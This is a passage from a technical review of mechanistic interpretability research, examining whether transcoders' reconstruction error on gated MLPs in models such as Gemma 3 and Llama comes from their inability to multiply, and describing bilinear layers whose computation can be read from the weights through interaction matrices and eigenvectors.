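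A single matrix, W_skip, can therefore represent the linear parts of thousands of neurons without activating any latents. In Gemma 3 4B it has about 6.6 million parameters, while the encoder and decoder of a transcoder with 262,000 latents have 1.3 billion. W_skip also eases the limit that a small number of active latents puts on the rank of the Jacobian, because its own rank can be up to 2,560.

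W_skip is limited because it applies the same linear map to every token. In the earlier example, the gate is closed on 90 per cent of tokens and σ(g) = 3 on the rest, while u averages zero. The best linear copy of this neuron is 0.3u, so latents have to add the missing 2.7u when the gate is open and cancel the extra 0.3u when it is closed.

McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections lowered FVU at a given L0 on Gemma 3, in both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders. Transcoders with skip connections also needed fewer latents to account for a given share of the influence on the prediction in an attribution graph for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B. That result comes from a single prompt, "The National Data Authority (N", and some of the reduction may come from the way the graph counts, since influence that passes through W_skip doesn't need a latent even though the matrix still needs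 explaining.

For Llama 3.2 1B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured an FVU of 0.15 for a published skip transcoder with about 131,000 latents and an L0 of 32. They give no figure for a matching transcoder without the skip connection, so this result doesn't show how much the connection reduces the error. The FVU also depends heavily on the activation rule, which the release doesn't state. The same weights give 0.15 with TopK and 0.99 with ReLU.

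### Gemma's second normalisation

The Gemma Scope 2 transcoders have to predict the MLP's output after Gemma 3's second normalisation. If y is the raw output, the target is

w ⊙ y / rms(y),

where w is a list of learned weights and rms(y) is the root mean square of y's entries. The weights are fixed, so they can simply rescale the neurons' output directions. The division cannot, because rms(y) depends on what all the neurons do on that token. Llama and Qwen 3 have no such step.

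Suppose two neurons write in perpendicular directions and have activations of 3 and 4. If we ignore w and divide by the vector's length for simplicity, the output is (0.6, 0.8). If the second neuron switches off, the output becomes (1, 0), so the first neuron's contribution rises from 0.6 to 1 although its activation has not changed. A latent that copies only the first neuron cannot reproduce this, because its activation would have to depend on the second neuron too.

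The normalisation also changes the derivatives. If neuron i has output direction d_i, then its effect on the normalised output, again ignoring w, is

(d_i − (ŷ · d_i) ŷ) / rms(y),

where ŷ is the unit vector in the direction of y. The subtraction removes whatever part of d_i points along the current output. In the extreme case where y already points exactly along d_i, a small increase in the neuron's activation has no effect at all. So even if a transcoder copied every product gu accurately, it would still have to learn how the neurons' contributions interact through the normalisation.

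Shabalin and Piotrowski observe that Gemma 3 transcoders have a higher KL than Llama and Qwen transcoders at a similar L0, and they attribute this to the second normalisation. The models and transcoders also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the normalisation.

The normalised target may be easier to learn in one respect. It has the same length on every token before w is applied, so the transcoder doesn't have to reproduce the very large outputs that products can generate. But weak outputs then count as much as strong ones, so an FVU measured after the normalisation weights tokens differently from one measured before it.

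### Measurements on Gemma 3 4B

The table shows Shabalin and Piotrowski's results for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B on one million tokens of held-out text. Their transcoders and those in Gemma Scope 2 predict different targets, so the FVU figures are comparable only within each group.

| Group | Transcoder | L0 | FVU | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Standard TopK | 64 | 0.166 | 0.77 |
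| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Standard TopK | 32 | 0.195 | 1.29 |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Started at neuron directions | 32 | 0.209 | 1.16 |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Latents tied to neurons | 32 | 0.221 | 1.15 |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Latents drawn towards groups of neurons | 32 | 0.213 | 1.38 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Lower L0 | 47 | 0.156 | 4.59 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Higher L0 | 154 | 0.106 | 1.23 |

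The methods in the third, fourth and fifth rows are meant to make latents easier to relate to neurons. The third initialises each encoder to a neuron's effective encoder. In the fourth, each pairing of a neuron and a sign has 16 latents, which can be active only when that neuron is among the layer's strongest. The fifth adds a training term that favours latents that resemble a combination of four neurons.

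Among the four transcoders with an L0 of 32, the standard one has the lowest FVU but not the lowest KL. Starting at neuron directions raised FVU by 7 per cent and lowered KL by 10 per cent. Tying the latents to neurons gave the highest FVU and the lowest KL. These differences are small and may be partly due to chance variation in training. Of the two Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, the one with the higher L0 has a third less FVU but almost three quarters less KL.

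The lower-L0 Gemma Scope 2 transcoder has six times the KL of the standard TopK transcoder with an L0 of 64. The second normalisation may contribute to this gap. The test text may also favour the TopK transcoders, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained them on text from the same source.

The KL values are so large that they probably come from replacing the MLPs in all 34 layers, even though the results appear under layer 22. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained five transcoders on every layer of this model, and the table includes five of theirs. If the KL values do come from replacing every MLP, they describe the whole model while the FVU describes one layer, so differences between layers could explain some of the disagreement between the two metrics.

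FVU figures from separate evaluations are even harder to compare. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average FVU of 0.049 across all layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, using TopK with K = 64. Those transcoders have only 40,960 latents each, yet their FVU is less than a third of the 0.166 in the table above. The figures come from different versions of the model and different sets of layers, so they don't show that the narrower transcoders are better. The paper also reports an FVU of 0.049 for K = 128 and 0.054 for K = 256. Allowing more active latents should lower FVU, so differences of this size may reflect how well training went.

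A few unusual tokens can also have a large effect on FVU. Suppose 99 tokens each contribute 1 to the variance of the MLP's output and one token contributes 900. If a transcoder reproduces the large output perfectly and leaves 20 per cent of the variance unexplained on the others, its FVU is 19.8 / 999, or about 0.02. Excluding the large token would raise it to 0.2. In practice, the first few positions in a text often produce extreme activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski exclude the first two, three or eight positions, depending on the analysis.

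### Replacing the MLP with its own strongest neurons

The pruned MLP from the Jacobian comparison, which keeps only the k most active neurons on each token, can also replace the full MLP. Those neurons still compute σ(g)u exactly, so the loss of accuracy comes from leaving out the others.

Ameisen and colleagues reported that neurons were worse than transcoders on both FVU and KL. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same for untuned neurons on Gemma 3 4B, where the KL was high and the FVU was above 1. They suspect that the second normalisation is responsible. To see how it could be, suppose the MLP's full output has length 10, while the strongest neurons alone give a vector of length 2 whose cosine with the full output is 0.4. The squared error is then 88 per cent of the full output's squared length, and this ratio is the FVU if outputs average to zero. Normalisation stretches the short vector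 to length 10, which raises the error to 120 per cent.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained corrections to the pruned output, which is called y here. The simplest is a linear map,

ŷ = W_recon y + b,

which starts as the identity. Since y is already a weighted sum of output directions, W_recon only gives each neuron a new output direction. It doesn't change which neurons are active on a given input or how strongly. A second version adds a skip connection, W_skip x. A third also adds a small learned term for each active neuron, with separate vectors for positive and negative activations. They trained each correction on about 160 million tokens to reduce both FVU and KL.

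| Correction | FVU | KL |
|---|---|---|
| None | Highest; above 1 on Gemma 3 4B | High on Gemma 3 4B |
| Linear map | Higher than the transcoders | Lower than the transcoders |
| Linear map and skip connection | Lower than with the linear map alone | No improvement over the linear map |
| Linear map, skip connection and neuron terms | Equal to or lower than without the neuron terms | No improvement over the linear map |

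Their main text and appendix differ on how the last two versions compare with transcoders on FVU. In the main text, they write that the extra terms close part of the gap. In the appendix, they rank the transcoders between the linear map alone and the version with a skip connection, which would mean the skip connection more than closes the gap. In both, neurons with the linear map alone have a higher FVU and a lower KL than transcoders. The pattern recurs across the models they tested.

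Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that part of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's predictions. The skip connection improved the neurons' FVU but not their KL, which supports this conclusion. Much of the linear part that a skip connection absorbs may therefore matter little to the model's behaviour, at least once the linear map is in place.

The comparison between neurons and transcoders is less clear, because the neurons' corrections were trained to reduce KL directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski evaluated the transcoders on the same text but don't report any similar extra training for them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* addresses this problem in a different comparison by retraining its transcoders to minimise KL.

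A short period of fine-tuning might be enough. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of the Gemma Scope 2 models with the objective

(MSE + αβ KL) / (1 + β), where α = MSE / KL.

MSE is the reconstruction error, and β sets the relative weight of the KL term. The factor α puts the two terms on the same scale, and training treats it as a constant. For example, if MSE is 0.2 and KL is 0.05, then α is 4, and with β = 1 each term contributes 0.1. Fine-tuning a transcoder this way and comparing it with corrected neurons would show how much of the neurons' advantage comes from the training objective.

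### Replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues introduced the replacement score, which is the share of influence in an attribution graph that passes from the input tokens to the prediction only through latents. The rest passes through at least one error node, which represents a layer's reconstruction error. The score is 1 if the transcoders reproduce the MLP outputs exactly. It is closer to a test of reconstruction than of replacement, because the error nodes keep the model's behaviour unchanged.

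Shabalin and Piotrowski compared replacement scores for neurons and transcoders on Gemma 3 4B, using 30 prompts. At an L0 between 10 and 100, a practical range for circuit analysis, the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders scored higher than the pruned neurons, but the TopK transcoders did not. As L0 grows, the neurons' score approaches 1 because the graph eventually includes the whole MLP.

Ranking the transcoders by replacement score nearly reverses their ranking by KL. The lower-L0 Gemma Scope 2 transcoder, which has by far the highest KL in the earlier table, ties with the higher-L0 version for the best replacement score at low L0. The TopK transcoder with a KL of 0.77 comes from the group that did no better than neurons. A graph can therefore route more of its influence through latents even when those latents, used without error nodes, change the model's predictions much more.

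In a larger set of up to 200 prompts per model, Shabalin and Piotrowski also found lower median scores for larger models.

| Model | Median replacement score |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.40 |

In the largest Gemma and Qwen models, half or more of the influence passes through at least one error node. Larger models generally have more layers, so a path has more chances to pass through one. The transcoders for different model families also differ in width, L0 and training, so the scores don't show which family is easier to approximate.

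### Why a low FVU can hide missing products

FVU measures the size of errors, not their effect on the model's prediction. Suppose an MLP's output varies along two directions. The first has a variance of 99 and no effect on later layers, while the second has a variance of 1 and determines whether the model predicts "is" or "are". A transcoder that reproduces only the first has an FVU of 0.01 but loses the information that determines the verb. One that reproduces the second exactly, but only half the variance of the first, has an FVU of about 0.5 and leaves the prediction unchanged.

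Sparse autoencoders show the same mismatch. Lieberum and colleagues found similar FVU for autoencoders on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs of Gemma 2, but those on the residual stream increased the loss more. McDougall and colleagues found the same on Gemma 3. The residual stream carries everything that later layers receive from earlier ones, so an error of the same relative size there raises the loss more.

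FVU is especially insensitive to leaving out a product that is rarely active. Suppose a layer's output has a total variance of 100, and one neuron with an output direction of length 1 has an activation of 10 on one token in a thousand and 0 on all others. Leaving this neuron out adds about 0.1 to the average squared error, so FVU rises by only 0.001. But on the tokens where the neuron is active, the missing contribution has a squared length of 100, equal to the layer's total variance.

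KL measures effects on predictions, but it is also averaged over tokens. If leaving out the neuron causes a KL of 2 on that one token in a thousand, the average rises by only 0.002. The 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B may be a real example, since most ordinary text contains no sums. Testing whether a transcoder has copied products like the ones these neurons compute requires inputs that use them, such as the addition problems described earlier.

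## Whether missing multiplication explains the shortfall

Transcoders on Gemma and Llama leave part of the MLP's output unexplained and match its derivatives poorly. Their latents cannot multiply, so it is natural to blame the missing multiplication. The argument has three steps:

1. Gated layers compute graded products that matter to the model's output.
2. A sparse ReLU layer can copy graded products only by using many latents or accepting an error.
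3. So the error that researchers measure comes from the missing multiplication.

Good evidence supports the first step, although the earlier experiments that capped large gate values suggest that the exact size of these values matters less than whether the gate is open. The second step is proven for individual products, but a transcoder only has to copy the sum of thousands of them, which could be easier.

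The third step doesn't follow from the other two, because limited width, limited L0 and imperfect training would cause error even if the MLP contained no products.

### Three sources of error

Let E be the FVU of a trained transcoder, and let E_min be the lowest FVU that any ReLU transcoder with the same width and L0 could reach. Let G_min be the lowest FVU possible if each latent could also multiply, with an activation of ReLU(e·x − b)(v·x + c). Then

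E = (E − E_min) + (E_min − G_min) + G_min.

E − E_min is the error due to training. E_min − G_min is the error due to the missing multiplication. It cannot be negative, because a multiplying latent with v = 0 and c = 1 is an ordinary ReLU latent. G_min is the error due to the limits on width and L0. The argument holds only if E_min − G_min makes up most of E.

Sparsity alone can cause a large error. Suppose a token activates 100 neurons whose outputs are perpendicular and equally large. A transcoder with 64 active latents, each perfectly copying a different neuron, misses 36 per cent of the squared output, whether or not the neurons multiply. Something similar happens in real models, where the pruned MLPs that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested computed their products exactly but had a higher FVU than transcoders, even with a linear correction.

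Raising L0 doesn't show whether missing multiplication causes the shortfall. Doubling K lowered FVU on Gemma 3 4B, but the extra active latents could have helped by covering more neurons or by approximating each product more closely.

### Transcoders on models without gates

If missing multiplication were the only problem, transcoders should copy ungated MLPs almost perfectly. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im et al., 2025) trained transcoders on three ungated models, GPT-2 small, Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B, and on the gated Llama 3.2 3B. The transcoders for the ungated models still made noticeable errors. In one test, each model continued a text from its first four words, with and without a transcoder in place of one MLP. Given "British Columbia takes in", Pythia 410M continued with $1.5 billion from the sale of oil and gas reserves. With the transcoder, it continued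 with "the world".

Skip connections also help on ungated models. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) describes a TopK transcoder with K = 32 for the sixth layer of Pythia 160M. Adding a skip connection made it more accurate without lowering its interpretability scores. This layer has no gated products, but its activation function has a linear part of its own. The same is true of ReLU, since

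ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

If z follows a standard normal distribution, the linear term z/2 accounts for 73 per cent of the variance of ReLU(z). Pythia's GELU also splits into z/2 and a symmetric remainder. The benefit of a skip connection on Gemma is therefore not evidence that products caused the error.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model in which the correct transcoder is known in advance. It has five layers and learned from short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons and computes

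MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x)),

with K = 8. This MLP has no gate, and its form is the same as a TopK transcoder's. A transcoder with 8,192 latents and K = 8 could copy it exactly, so E_min and G_min are both zero and any remaining error comes from training.

Korznikov and colleagues trained such a transcoder on one layer and reached a normalised squared error of 0.01, but it recovered the neurons only approximately. When they matched each neuron's output direction to the closest decoder direction, the average cosine was 0.709, compared with 0.661 for a transcoder with K = 4.

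A transcoder can have a low error even when it recovers the neurons imperfectly, because strong, frequently active neurons account for most of the error, while the average cosine counts every neuron equally. About 3.5 per cent of the model's neurons are almost never active, so a transcoder has little chance to learn them.

The testbed also provides some indirect evidence that gating matters. A sparse autoencoder of the same width and K had an error of 0.038, almost four times the transcoder's. This fits the earlier results. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders compared well with autoencoders on GPT-2 small, which is ungated, but transcoders did not compare well on Gemma 2 2B, which is gated. Gating is only one of several possible reasons for that difference between the models.

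### Copying a gated layer with another gated layer

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether a layer that can multiply would recover the neurons of a gated MLP. They used the MLP at layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B as the teacher and trained new GeGLU layers, the students, to reproduce its output, each on about 330 million tokens. The students can multiply, and all their neurons can be active at once, so neither missing multiplication nor sparsity limits them.

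The table shows how many teacher neurons had a close match in each student, with a cosine threshold of 0.7 on both the input and output sides.

| Student neurons | Teacher neurons with a match |
|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% |
| 5,120 | 28.2% |
| 2,560 | 6.3% |
| 1,280 | 0.9% |

The largest student has the same architecture and width as the teacher, so it could have copied the teacher perfectly. It still left more than a quarter of the neurons unmatched, and almost half at a threshold of 0.9. So unmatched neurons in a transcoder are not good evidence of missing multiplication.

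The students mostly missed weak neurons. The mean squared activation of the teacher's neurons varies by a factor of about 10,000, and it predicted which neurons had a match, with an AUC of 0.73 for the largest student and 0.94 for the smallest. Missing the weak neurons reduces accuracy only slightly. The largest student had an FVU of only 0.023, and the smallest, which had almost no matches, had one of 0.152.

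Imperfect training therefore explains many of the unmatched neurons, but perhaps not much of the error. Even when an exact copy was possible, training left an error of 0.01 in the ungated testbed and 0.023 in the largest student. The standard TopK transcoder with K = 64 had an FVU of 0.166, although at a different layer. If transcoders train about as well as these students, most of their error must come from sparsity, width or missing multiplication. But they may well train less effectively, since only 64 of their roughly 262,000 latents are active on each token.

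Narrow students also show that a layer with multiplication can still spread one neuron's function over several others. One teacher neuron responds to an opening bracket in an aside. In the student with 2,560 neurons, no neuron has similar weights. Instead, a neuron that responds to dashes supplies much of the same effect by pushing the output in the right direction in similar contexts. On 87 of the 100 tokens that activate this dash neuron most, the teacher's bracket neuron is among the 32 strongest in its layer.

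Korznikov and colleagues found the same kind of mixing in a layer without a gate. They trained an ordinary ReLU layer of 1,024 neurons to copy one of their sparse layers, which had 8,192 neurons. Each neuron in the smaller layer was associated mainly with about 150 neurons in the sparse layer. One combined four unrelated functions, including predicting body parts after "own" and time expressions after "upon". Latents that blend several neurons are therefore not a sign of missing multiplication either.

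### Starting latents at neuron directions

If a transcoder lacks copies of some neurons because of its random starting point, a better starting point should supply them. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with neuron initialisation, which sets each encoder to the up-plus-gate or up-minus-gate direction of a randomly chosen neuron, in either orientation, with a little noise added. The decoders started at zero, and training was otherwise unchanged.

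This produced the rise in encoder matches from 11 to 92 per cent mentioned earlier. Part of the increase is automatic, because TopK encoders often stay close to their initial weights. Most latents still did not match a neuron in both encoder and decoder, because many decoders ended up pointing in other directions.

A mixture-of-experts model gave a similar result. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, so a typical transcoder of 262,144 latents has almost enough for two latents per neuron, one for each sign. With ordinary training, a transcoder represented only 25.6 per cent of the neurons. Neuron initialisation raised this to 44.0 per cent.

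Initialisation therefore strongly affects which latents a transcoder learns, but changing it did not improve reconstruction. In the earlier comparison on Gemma 3 4B, neuron initialisation slightly raised FVU, although it lowered KL. This suggests that random starting directions were not a major cause of the reconstruction error. It doesn't show whether sparsity or missing multiplication was a major cause, because even a latent that points exactly along a neuron's effective encoder cannot reproduce a graded product.

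Missing multiplication also doesn't explain why many latents fail to recur when researchers retrain a transcoder with a new random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two sparse autoencoders on the output of the same MLP, with 262,144 latents and K = 64. Autoencoders don't have to reproduce any multiplication, but only 4.8 per cent of their latents recurred, compared with about 8 per cent for a transcoder of the same size. Most of the recurring latents matched a neuron, as in transcoders. Only 1.2 per cent of the autoencoder latents that matched no neuron recurred.

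### Replacements that can multiply

A more direct test is to give the replacement layer a way to multiply and see whether the error falls. Oldfield and colleagues did this with a layer they call a Mixture of Decoders. It computes

MxD(x) = (C a) ⊙ (D z).

Here z is a hidden layer as wide as the original MLP's, with all its neurons active, and D maps it to the output. The vector a holds the weights of many small units called experts. Only the K largest weights are non-zero, and each active expert rescales the entries of the output in its own way. For Llama 3.2 3B, z is a SwiGLU hidden layer, so the replacement multiplies once inside z and again when the experts rescale the output.

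A Mixture of Decoders with 86,015 experts preserved Llama's predictions better than a transcoder with 98,304 latents at every K tested. Both had about 604 million parameters. Across four models, the Mixture of Decoders' reconstruction error at small K was up to ten times lower.

But the layers differ in more than multiplication:

- **The hidden layer is dense.** K limits the number of active experts, but all the neurons in z remain active. If the experts' rescaling always multiplied the output by one, the layer would reduce to an ordinary MLP with the original's architecture and could copy it exactly. Oldfield and colleagues found that training does tend to produce a shared expert that applies a common transformation to every token.
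- **Each expert can affect the whole output.** With 32 active latents, a transcoder's output on a token is a combination of only 32 decoder directions. A single expert has no such limit. In a related design with restricted experts, accuracy fell but remained much better than a transcoder's.
- **The advantage also appears without a gate.** Mixtures of Decoders beat transcoders on GPT-2 and Pythia too, so at least part of their advantage has nothing to do with copying a gated layer's products.

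In a further experiment, Oldfield and colleagues came closer to isolating the gate by keeping the experts and K = 32 but changing the type of hidden layer in z. On Llama, a SwiGLU hidden layer gave almost ten times less error than a ReLU or GELU one. The SwiGLU version has one extra weight matrix, but this is only about 4 per cent of the layer's parameters. On the ungated models, switching from ReLU to the models' original GELU at most halved the error.

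This is the best evidence here that a missing gate can cause a large error. The ungated hidden layers had about 8,200 neurons to approximate the same number of gated ones, and the experts' multiplications did not make up for the missing gate. However, the result applies to dense hidden layers. A transcoder has many more units but can use only a few at once, so the error from a missing gate could be quite different.

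Lindsey and colleagues developed another replacement that multiplies, a sparse mixture of linear transforms. They were partly responding to the way transcoders handle addition, with separate latents for facts such as "6 + 9 ends in 5". Covering every pair of final digits this way takes 100 latents, whereas adding two angles on a circle takes only four products. Their layer computes

f(x) = Σ φ(e_t·x − b_t) U_t V_t x,

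where φ is an activation function that makes most terms zero. Each active term multiplies a gate by a linear transform of the input. If U_t is a single column, V_t a single row and φ a ReLU, the term is

ReLU(e_t·x − b_t)(v_t·x)u_t,

which is a gated neuron with a ReLU gate. A mixture made only of such terms would be a transcoder with gated latents.

Lindsey and colleagues used much larger transforms, with ranks from 32 to 512. On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, their smallest mixtures were more accurate at a given L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. On another model, the mixtures also matched the MLP's derivatives much better. But one active transform of rank 512 can do far more than one active latent, and Lindsey and colleagues do not say whether either model's MLPs are gated. The comparison therefore supports using richer units but does not isolate the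 effect of multiplication.

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shows that very small multiplying units can also work well when few are active. He trained language models whose MLP layers select a few neurons from a large pool. Each selected neuron computes

g_i(w_i·x),

where g_i is a linear reading of x, so it is a bilinear neuron that switches on only when g_i is among the largest. In models of 1.2 billion parameters, this layer reached a perplexity of 18.2, while adding an activation function to the neurons raised it to at least 20.6. Schug trained the layers as part of new models, so the result doesn't show how well they would copy an existing MLP. But it does make sparse, multiplying latents a plausible design for a transcoder.

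### An experiment to separate the causes

A clearer test would use two language models that differ only in whether their MLPs have a gate. Schug trained ordinary GELU and SwiGLU models on the same text with matched computing budgets, so a suitable pair is feasible. A closer pair would use GELU and GeGLU, which share an activation function. Gemma 3 normalises the MLP's output, which adds interactions between neurons, so neither model should do this.

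Researchers would then train two kinds of transcoder on each model, one with ReLU latents and one with latents that compute ReLU(e·x − b)(v·x + c). A multiplying latent has three weight vectors instead of two, so 262,144 ReLU latents have about as many parameters as 175,000 multiplying ones. Researchers should compare the two kinds at equal L0, once with equal numbers of latents and once with equal numbers of parameters.

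| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| ReLU latents do equally well on both models | Gating is not an important cause of the error |
| ReLU latents do worse on the gated model, and multiplying latents close the gap | Missing multiplication causes the extra error |
| Multiplying latents help equally on both models | More flexible latents help, whatever the target |
| ReLU latents do worse on the gated model, and multiplying latents do not help | Something else makes the gated layer harder to copy, such as more neurons being active at once |

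If letting latents multiply lowered FVU from 0.20 to 0.12 on the gated model and from 0.15 to 0.14 on the ungated one, the improvements would be 0.08 and 0.01. About 0.07 of the gated model's error would then be specific to approximating a gated layer with latents that cannot multiply. Training several transcoders with different seeds would show whether a difference of this size could be due to chance. Measuring KL and Jacobian alignment would show whether the same cause also affects predictions and derivatives.

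An experiment that takes less compute could measure how much error the missing gate adds without any sparsity. Shabalin and Piotrowski's largest student has 10,240 gated neurons, and an ungated GELU layer with 15,360 neurons has the same number of weights. If the ungated student also reached an FVU near 0.023, a dense layer would need no gate to copy this MLP well, and sparsity would become the more likely reason for the transcoders' higher error. If its FVU were several times higher, the missing gate would add substantial error even with every neuron available.

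## Reading a bilinear layer's computation from its weights

A transcoder approximates the products in an existing model. Researchers can instead build a model whose products they can read directly. A bilinear layer, which is a gated MLP without σ, allows this because each output is a weighted sum of products of two input entries, with fixed weights. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposed using bilinear layers for this reason. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) developed the proposal into a method and tested it on image classifiers and small language models.

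Sharkey's argument concerns how features of the input combine. Suppose two features are present with strengths a₁ and a₂, and a bilinear neuron has a gate value of 2a₁ + a₂ and an up value of 3a₂. Its activation is

(2a₁ + a₂)(3a₂) = 6a₁a₂ + 3a₂².

Each term involves at most two features. A third feature would add new terms but leave the existing ones unchanged. In a ReLU or SwiGLU neuron, a third feature could open or close the gate and change the effect of the other two, so no fixed list of pairs describes the neuron. Sharkey hoped that researchers could understand a layer through its pairwise rules instead of listing every feature it can produce. His note contains no experiments and leaves open whether bilinear layers would stay competitive in larger models.

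### From one neuron to an interaction matrix

A bilinear neuron's activation can be written with a matrix in the middle:

gu = (w_gate · x)(w_up · x) = xᵀ(w_gate w_upᵀ)x.

The entry in row j and column k of w_gate w_upᵀ is the weight on the product x_j x_k. For example, if the input is two-dimensional, the gate weights are (1, 0) and the up weights are (0, 1), then the activation is x₁x₂ and the matrix has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0).

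Some of the information in this matrix is redundant. Since x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same number, only the sum of their two weights matters, and we can split that sum equally between them. The example matrix then has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). More generally, any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part A, for which Aᵀ = −A. The antisymmetric part contributes nothing to the output because xᵀAx equals its own negative and is therefore zero. Swapping a bilinear neuron's gate and up weights therefore doesn't change what it computes.

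A whole layer has one such matrix for each entry of its output. Stacked together, they form a third-order tensor, which is a table of numbers with three indices:

B_ajk = ½ Σ_n D_an (G_nj U_nk + G_nk U_nj).

D, G and U stand for W_down, W_gate and W_up, and n indexes the neurons. The coefficient B_ajk multiplies x_j x_k in output entry a. The smallest language model that Pearce and colleagues studied has a 512-dimensional residual stream, so B has 134 million entries. The three weight matrices that determine B together have only 3.1 million.

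Researchers rarely need the whole tensor. They can choose an output direction r, such as the direction that raises the probability of a particular word, and add up the matrices, weighting each by the corresponding entry of r. The sum is the interaction matrix Q, and xᵀQx is exactly the layer's output along r.

Different sets of neurons can have the same interaction matrix Q, because Q depends only on their combined computation. Suppose one neuron computes (x₁ + x₂)² and adds it to the output along r, while another computes (x₁ − x₂)² and subtracts it. Together they contribute 4x₁x₂. A single neuron with gate weights (4, 0) and up weights (0, 1) would give the same Q.

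### Turning interactions into signed squares

A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ_i and perpendicular unit eigenvectors v_i, so

xᵀQx = Σ λ_i (v_i · x)².

Each eigenvector defines one weighted sum of the input, which the layer squares. The eigenvalue determines whether the square raises or lowers the output, and by how much. No term mixes two eigenvectors, so their contributions add up.

In the two-dimensional example, the eigenvalues are +½ and −½. Their eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which point along gate plus up and gate minus up. The formula gives the identity used earlier to copy a product with ReLU latents:

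x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

At x = (3, 2), the two terms are 25/4 and 1/4, and their difference is 6, the correct value. The two directions are the same as the neuron's effective encoders, but here the decomposition is exact for every input.

For a neuron with any gate and up weights, the two eigenvalues are

½(w_gate · w_up ± |w_gate||w_up|).

If the weight vectors are perpendicular, the eigenvalues are equal and opposite. If they are parallel, one eigenvalue is zero and a single square is enough. One neuron never needs more than two squares. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) also makes this point.

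The number of squares for one output direction cannot exceed the dimension of the input. A bilinear layer with the dimensions of Gemma 3 4B's MLP would have 10,240 neurons but at most 2,560 squares per output direction. Keeping only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value gives the best approximation to Q for that number of terms. But this ranking uses only the weights, so an eigenvector can rank highly even if real inputs seldom point along it.

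Biases fit into the same scheme. If the gate and up values include constants b and c, the activation becomes

(g + b)(u + c) = gu + cg + bu + bc,

which has a linear part as well as a product. Adding an entry to x that always equals 1 turns these extra parts into ordinary interactions. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because this did not reduce performance.

### Three starting points

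What researchers can compute from the tensor depends on what they already know about the layer's inputs and outputs.

If they have a dictionary of meaningful directions on both sides, they can calculate how strongly each pair of input features drives each output feature. Pearce and colleagues take both dictionaries from sparse autoencoders. Let f_b and f_c be the decoder directions of two input latents, and let Q_a be the interaction matrix for the encoder direction of output latent a. The strength of the interaction is f_bᵀQ_a f_c, and the output latent's activation is approximately

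ReLU(Σ_b Σ_c (f_bᵀQ_a f_c) z_b z_c),

where z_b and z_c are the input latents' activations. The interaction strengths are exact, but their sum misses whatever part of the input the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

The number of interactions grows with the square of the input dictionary's size. A dictionary of 2,048 latents has about 2.1 million pairs for every output latent, and one of 262,144 latents would have about 34 billion. If 30 input latents are active on a token, only 465 of those pairs can contribute, counting each latent's pair with itself. But a claim about every possible input would have to cover all the pairs, including those whose latents are never active together in the researchers' data.

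If only the output directions are known, the eigenvectors show which input directions affect each of them. This requires no input dictionary, but each output direction has its own set of eigenvectors, so 2,048 output latents in a 512-dimensional model would have about a million in total. Only eigenvectors for the same output direction are guaranteed to be perpendicular.

If neither side is known, a higher-order singular value decomposition (SVD), which Sharkey had suggested, can find the layer's most important output directions. It flattens B into a matrix with one row per output entry and one column per pair of input entries, then applies an ordinary SVD. Each component has an output direction and an interaction matrix, which researchers can split into eigenvectors as before. In a handwritten-digit classifier, the most important output direction roughly separated digits with a strong vertical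 line, such as 1, 4 and 7, from those with a strong horizontal line, especially 5. Pearce and colleagues did not find these components easier to interpret than the eigenvectors for individual digits.

### Image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues first tried the method on MNIST, a standard dataset of small handwritten digit images. Their classifier has a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear output with a direction for each digit. Because the embedding is linear, they could map every eigenvector back to the pixels and view it as an image.

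The strongest eigenvectors look like parts of digits. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the lower part. The negative eigenvectors tend to detect signs of another digit, such as an upward curve where the top stroke of a 5 should be. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues are large enough to matter.

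In *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier version of the work, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) measured how many eigenvectors a classifier needs. For each digit, they kept only the ten eigenvectors out of 300 with the largest eigenvalues, and accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point.

The top eigenvectors were also similar when Pearce and colleagues trained models of the same size from different random starting points, with an average cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on model size. The transcoder tests described earlier instead retrain the transcoder on one fixed model. Here the remaining differences come from the models, because the decomposition involves no training and gives the same eigenvectors every time for a fixed bilinear layer and output direction, as long as no two eigenvalues are equal.

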